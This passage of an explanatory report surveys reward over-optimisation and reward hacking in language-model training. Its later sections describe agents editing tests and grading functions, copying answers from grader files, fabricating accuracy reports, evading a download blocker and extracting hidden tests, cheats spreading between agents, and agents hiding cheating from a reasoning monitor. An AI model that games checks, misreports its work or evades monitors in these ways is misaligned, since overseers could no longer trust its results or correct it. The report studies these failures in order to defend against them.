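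### The over-optimisation curves

Tracking real quality during training would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

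The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed a simple formula for each method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α means a steeper initial rise, and a larger β means the gains run out sooner.

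For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 answers. Ten answers bring 83 per cent of the possible gain, and 1,000 answers lose only 5 per cent of it. The gold score would not return to 0 until d reached 4, at about 24 million answers. With constants like these, sampling too many or too few answers in best-of-n does fairly little harm. However, the proxy score keeps rising throughout, so the developer cannot use it to find the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000,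 and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its gold score also starts to decline at a higher KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation pressure different methods apply. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

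Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, since independent, normally distributed error would slow the improvement without reversing it.

Larger reward models raised the peak and made the decline gentler. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. The larger of the two language models tested gained less because it started from a higher score, but it did not over-optimise more.

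Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the chatbot test by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a penalty prevented a large loss, because stopping early might have prevented that loss too.

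Because the gold model defines the target, the experiment cannot detect any difference between what raters choose and what they really want. The curves therefore probably understate the problem.

### What later measurements changed

Many developers now use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO reverses the earlier result that the best solution to the penalised objective scales each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), and treats

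β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

as the score of answer y, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to prompt x. It puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The proxy has moved inside the language model, but it is still an estimate from a limited set of human choices.

DPO over-optimises as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results surprisingly well. With a weak penalty, models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion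 weights, began to over-optimise almost immediately. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer has to generate answers and judge them to find out when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

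√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Tests of the effect of M, the number of comparisons, used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language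 model, and they included no human labels.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest reward gain that any method could achieve at each level of KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two reinforcement learning methods fell well short. This supports the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently, and suggests that some of the divergence during training adds risk without any benefit.

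### Length, lists and confident language

Many of the errors that training exploits involve style. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against reward models for helpfulness and found that the share of its answers with lists rose to about 50 per cent. In the human comparisons, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers had lists, so the developer could not have foreseen the increase from these totals. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong but also made them less useful.

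Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated such features, including length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness, by rewriting answers to exaggerate one at a time. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Jargon can make an answer sound expert without making it more helpful, and vague claims are hard to prove wrong.

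The training data explains some of this. Where only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer only 54.4 per cent of the time. They may not have liked the jargon itself, because better answers may use more technical terms. A reward model cannot directly distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for better answers that contain it. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

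Some preferences about style are reasonable. The reward models favoured lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people liked lists too, and the models and people disagreed least on this feature, at about 15 per cent. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a thorough answer with evidence is often both longer and better, and that users sometimes ask for detail.

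Length bias is difficult to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models on short and wordy answers to mathematics questions. An older model rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised it. Correcting length alone may also shift the pressure to another feature associated with high scores, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length in DPO did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

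### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a full account of the goblin habit mentioned earlier, which is the best-documented example of a small reward error in a commercial product. The "Nerdy" personality was one of several styles ChatGPT users could choose, and OpenAI designed its reward to encourage playful, enthusiastic language.

The first clear signs came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning odd creatures asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not look into them further for several months.

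Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instruction to use playful language explained part of the difference, but not why mentions were increasing from one model to the next.

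The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had intended this, but creature metaphors are one way to sound playful, and they evidently raised the score.

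The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. Reusing model outputs for fine-tuning spread the habit further. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

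OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to hold back on mentioning them. OpenAI did not retrain a model without the reward, which would have been the cleanest test of the explanation, but the comparisons within individual tasks are good evidence that the reward contributed.

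The habit of mentioning goblins may have lasted so long because its consequences were trivial. No evaluation scores fell, and a single goblin in an answer looked harmless or even charming. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, that habit could spread in the same way and would be harder to spot, because no single word would reveal it.

### AI judges and written rubrics

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another model to judge answers. Wang and colleagues note that the reward then measures a second model's approximation of human preferences, including that model's biases, rather than a simplified version of the preferences themselves. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

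A *rubric* makes the judging more explicit by listing weighted criteria for each prompt, such as "mentions the maximum dose". An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Developers can read and correct a rubric, which they can't easily do with a reward model's parameters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this holds up under training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

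With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks levelled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous check, and this share rose to 65 per cent during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With the strong judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, with no upward trend.

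Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. The most common was giving full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. They also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and for answers on the right topic that never made the required point.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the panel compared overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

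The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to including something, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each version only once. The judges of overall quality were also AI models, with biases of their own. But the same models reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, so differences between judges cannot explain the result.

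### Remedies and their costs

Stopping training early is the cheapest remedy, provided the developer can find the point where answer quality peaks. The training reward usually keeps rising past that point, so a separate measure is needed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference between their scores may only mean that one judge grades more leniently, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. The extra grading costs money, and the stronger judge may share some of those errors.

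Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect a weak judge's errors without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was removed. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The method would not reveal omissions in the rubric itself.

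An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others will not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported good results with labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons and were less optimistic. When they picked the best of 64 summaries, a single large reward model's choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90 per cent for five pretrained separately. These figures may be too high, because the summaries were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

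The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. The growth in lists and the longer summaries described earlier also occurred with ensembles, because every member had learned to score these features highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that even separate pretraining does not eliminate reward hacking. Pretraining five separate models is also expensive, and all five must score each answer.

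Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. The developer collects comparisons of the current model's answers, retrains the reward model on them and repeats the process. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

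Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three and some over-optimisation remained. The gold score fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 nats after one round, but stayed positive after four. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, although it made each reward model slower to train than the last.

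Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, so a developer who notices the problem late may have to discard that training. Wolf and colleagues used small models and got their labels from a gold model at almost no cost. With human raters, every round would add expense and delay.

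Auditing each reward signal can find errors that a combined score hides. An auditor can compare outputs with and without a feature, as OpenAI did with creature words, or rewrite answers to exaggerate it. The results can also be used to repair the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained one with extra pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, which reduced its disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent without harming its results on a standard benchmark. But an auditor has to suspect a feature before testing for it. OpenAI checked for goblins because a researcher happened to notice a few, and it found the cause too late to keep them out of the next model.

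## Automatic checkers and reward hacking

Agents have found ways to game automatic checkers, such as editing the test, looking up the answer or reporting work they never did. Developers had good reason to expect that tasks a program can mark would be harder to game than tasks that depend on human preferences, because length, jargon and flattery can raise a reward model's score but don't affect whether a program passes its unit tests.

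### Tasks a program can mark

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards means training a model against automatic checkers. Typical tasks are mathematics problems with one correct number and coding tasks that come with tests. An attempt usually scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

An automatic checker scores work by running it, rather than by predicting what people would think of it. The same attempt nearly always gets the same score, and pass-or-fail scoring avoids heavy-tailed errors.

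The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that most coding tasks suit this approach because unit tests provide "a reliable and scalable learning signal". The team supplemented programming-contest problems with tasks involving software libraries, several programming languages and the repair of security flaws. As the range of tasks grew, the model improved consistently on the team's own tests of coding skills. The finished model also scored 83.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 69.6 per cent for the team's general-purpose model, Qwen3-Next. Other differences in training probably contributed. Reward hacking is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because each AIME problem has a single whole-number answer, which leaves little to exploit for a model that has not already seen the answers.

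The team built the checkers for this training partly by having its own models write candidate tests and keeping those that agreed best with a set of independently generated solutions. This voting removes random mistakes, but if most of the solutions misread a task in the same way, a test with the same mistake is kept and training rewards the misreading.

### How one exploit spreads

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. It gives each attempt an *advantage*:

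advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a difficult fault. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes by editing a test. The average reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheating attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.6, and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.125/0.33, or about −0.4. Training then makes the steps of the cheating attempt more likely and those of the honest ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The calculation uses only the rewards, so a real repair would have received the same +2.6.

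If one attempt in 1,000 cheats, about 80 groups out of 10,000 will contain a cheat, which is probably enough to start the process. The table shows what happens as the exploit becomes more common, assuming all honest attempts fail.

| Attempts that pass by cheating | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
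| 8 of 8 | 0 | none left |

Training mostly promotes the cheat at first, then mostly suppresses the remaining honest attempts. When all eight attempts use the cheat, their scores are equal, so the task no longer changes the model, while the developer sees a perfect pass rate.

The exploit gets a smaller advantage on easier tasks. If four of the seven honest attempts also pass, the cheat's advantage falls to about +0.8, and the honest passes get the same. Cheating therefore gets the largest advantage on tasks the model cannot otherwise do. The Qwen team removed tasks that were too easy, along with failures that looked like noise, but a task that the model passes only occasionally, and by cheating, can look hard and useful.

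In seven of the GRPO training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), the models ended up passing the visible tests on 90 to 100 per cent of problems but the full set of tests on only 1.7 per cent, or one problem in 60. Reward hacking can also carry over to other coding work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment that allowed cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The reward hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The rate for Qwen3-8B was still 3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning.

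### What the exploits look like

The simplest exploit is to hard-code the answers. The program checks for the inputs used in a visible test and returns the expected outputs without calculating them, so it fails on almost any other input.

An agent with access to the checker can alter it instead of completing the task. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes several attempts by OpenAI's o3 to do this. In one, the model changed the comparison operation so that any two results counted as equal. In another, it replaced the grading function for programming-contest solutions with one that always reported success.

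Other agents find the solution somewhere the developer did not intend them to look. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps. An o3 agent listed the contents of the task folder, found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps.

An agent can also falsely report success without having an answer. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. Skipped or faked steps were the most common type of exploit in Thaman's tests, at 31 per cent, followed by leaked answers at 24 per cent.

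Models often describe these exploits as ordinary efficiency. Where Thaman could see a model's reasoning, it explicitly justified 72 per cent of the exploits, for example by citing a shortage of time. Models may still recognise cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, although it reliably defended what it had done on some other tasks.

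Some cases are hard to classify. METR's agents sometimes searched for contest answers because they wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere on the computer. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought training had probably taught the habit, but acknowledged that it might not really be cheating.

### Training with and without a blocker

Retrieval is a particular problem in software training, because developers build many of the tasks from public projects whose later versions contain the accepted repair. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, found that some ready-made training environments still contained these later versions, so a model could earn rewards during reinforcement learning by reading the repair in the project's history. Xiaomi's team followed the official fix for the benchmark and reported no further cheating of this kind.

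The Qwen team had removed the same material, along with the project's links to its online copy, before it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next. Late in training, agents began to reconnect the project to GitHub, which hosted it, or to download it again. The team responded by blocking any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and told the agent why. It did not want to cut off the internet because agents also need it to install software and read documentation.

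The team then plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, during training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve known repairs as it became more capable, so a higher score could come from better coding, better retrieval or both. With the blocker, the agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team interpreted as a new ability to sustain long pieces of work. Team members read transcripts and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating.

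This is strong evidence that training can find exploits developers have not foreseen, even after they apply the standard protections. It is weaker evidence that the blocker will keep working, because the rule checks for particular words in a single command, and an agent that split the download into two commands might avoid it.

### How often models cheat

The studies use different tasks and definitions, so their rates are not directly comparable. Even METR's figures for o3 vary widely. An early version of the model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the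 tasks may also have been harder.

METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating. It ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of five prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
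| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the range from 70 to 95 per cent is a difference of only five runs, which is too small to show that any wording made cheating more or less likely. A plain request was not enough to stop it. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores. But people could cheat in other ways, such as starting the clock late.

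Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step work such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, unlike the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues, where any pass is a cheat. The tests therefore measured whether a model would take a shortcut it did not need. A program identified exploits from the agents' commands and files. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs by hand and agreed with the program on 94 per cent of them. The table gives results for five of the models.

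| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same design and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated far more in all four types of task. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison supports a link between reinforcement learning and cheating but does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

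The harder tasks had more data, tighter limits and some misleading files, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although for models with rates near zero the increase was too small to be reliable on its own. This fits the eight-attempt example, in which cheating is rewarded most when honest attempts fail.

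In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made it easy for agents to cheat on problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, by letting them hard-code answers or edit the test files. Of the three commercial coding agents they also tested, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI showed some misaligned behaviour.

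Models cheat on other kinds of task too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. The institute counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. An AI monitor flagged attempts to cheat by every model, and probably missed others. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs of each model.

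All these figures come from tests, but the Transluce study of real coding sessions suggests that the behaviour also reaches users. It looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common, and that nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At that rate, a developer who runs hundreds of sessions a year could expect several such cases.

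The AI security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 16.6 to 44.1 per cent for four open-weight models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

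Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The company ran each variant only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

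Small changes to a test can shift these rates considerably. The informal study *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* found that models were sensitive to simple prompt changes, and concluded that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game. A model's rate therefore means little unless the task and prompt are reported with it.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. Rogero reports that the coding-tool company Cursor found more cheating by more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models did less reward hacking, and the AI Security Institute found no clear trend.

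Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement. Greater ability helps a model both find exploits and solve tasks honestly. The tasks that Zhong and colleagues used have no honest solution, so better coding cannot make cheating unnecessary. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured reflects weak engineering as well as cheating, so better coding can narrow it. A more capable model could therefore look worse on the first test and better on the second without any change in its willingness to cheat.

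A model's training seems to affect how often it cheats more than its ability does. The two models that completed the most tasks in Thaman's study were Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, and o3, which cheated in 11.8 per cent of cases. Newer models can cheat less than older ones from the same company. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent.

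However, a low rate on one set of tasks does not guarantee a low rate on another. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Thaman's best performer, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on them.

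The exploits have become more sophisticated. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because training had rewarded it for doing so. Recent agents read the grader's code, work out what it checks and plan several steps to get round those checks. Cheats like these would be harder to catch even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

### Cheating in groups of agents

Developers increasingly run agents in groups that share files and messages, so agents can copy one another's exploits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, each with a faulty test, and had similar instructions not to cheat.

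Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The record marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

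Other models responded differently. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies only to one model in one kind of team.

One of Vaid's two explanations for the spread is that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such message. The message also explains why a third of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

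The other explanation is that a teammate's code shows agents a method that works. An unattributed piece of cheating code raised the cheating rate among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Agents also copied cheats that had not been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Both explanations probably apply.

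Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

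Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In the networks, they kept it to 12 per cent instead of 30. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent cheated after the same warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

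### Better checkers and their limits

Hidden tests guard against hard-coded answers, because a program's author cannot hard-code answers to inputs they have never seen, but they help less against other exploits. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting cheats and found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, while hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Agents may also find the hidden tests. Rogero describes how METR discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract a task's hidden tests.

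Hiding a test can also change an agent's incentives. In Thaman's longer tasks, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that agents could not check themselves. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent cannot confirm that honest work will pass. The fifth step also came later in a long task, so the hidden check may not be the only cause.

Hardening the environment has the best measured results. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, checked each step separately, randomised intermediate results and made the scoring stricter. This cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The most effective change on its own reduced exploits by only 41.5 per cent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight flaws that recur in tests for agents and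 gives designers a checklist for avoiding them. A checklist can cover only known weaknesses, though, and an agent that cannot reach the answers may attack other systems to get them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

An AI reviewer can catch exploits that no one has listed in advance, but it has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote. The AI Security Institute found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. METR compared an AI monitor with a search for suspiciously high scores on the same set of runs. Both methods found the same two cheats, the monitor found two more, and the search found one that the monitor had missed.

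Using a reviewer's verdict as part of the reward is riskier, because training then favours cheats that the reviewer cannot detect. Vaid recounts an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, without punishing the model. Anthropic's inoculation prompting aims to limit the wider effects of cheating on a model's behaviour by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed.

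A detector that reads a model's internal activations may be harder to fool. In *hacktrace*, using one during training reduced cheating by 94.5 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model and increased honest solutions by 36.6 points. But at least two runs with another model ended in reward hacking despite the detector. In one, the model passed the visible tests on 91.7 per cent of problems but the full set of tests on only 6.7 per cent.

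The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no single checker is enough. According to Rogero's summary, monitoring and penalising known patterns of cheating during training reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and the problem grows as coding agents become too capable for checkers to assess reliably. Verifying code may then become a bigger constraint than writing it.

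Checkers, like reward models in an ensemble, work best together when they make different mistakes. If hidden tests and a reviewer each miss one cheat in five, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only one in 25. Shared errors are most likely when the same model, or a closely related one, writes the code, the tests and the review.

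## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

When training rewards a model for editing a test, the model could learn a single trick, such as adding a line that skips difficult tests, or a general habit of looking for ways round checks. Or it could become reward-seeking and act on its beliefs about the grader. Fixing the flaw stops the single trick, but a model with the general habit will exploit other flaws. A reward-seeking model might behave well on every graded task, then stop behaving well when it concludes that nobody is grading.

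### From one exploit to wider misbehaviour

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on examples of exploits, then testing them on 13 types not in the examples. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5 per cent.

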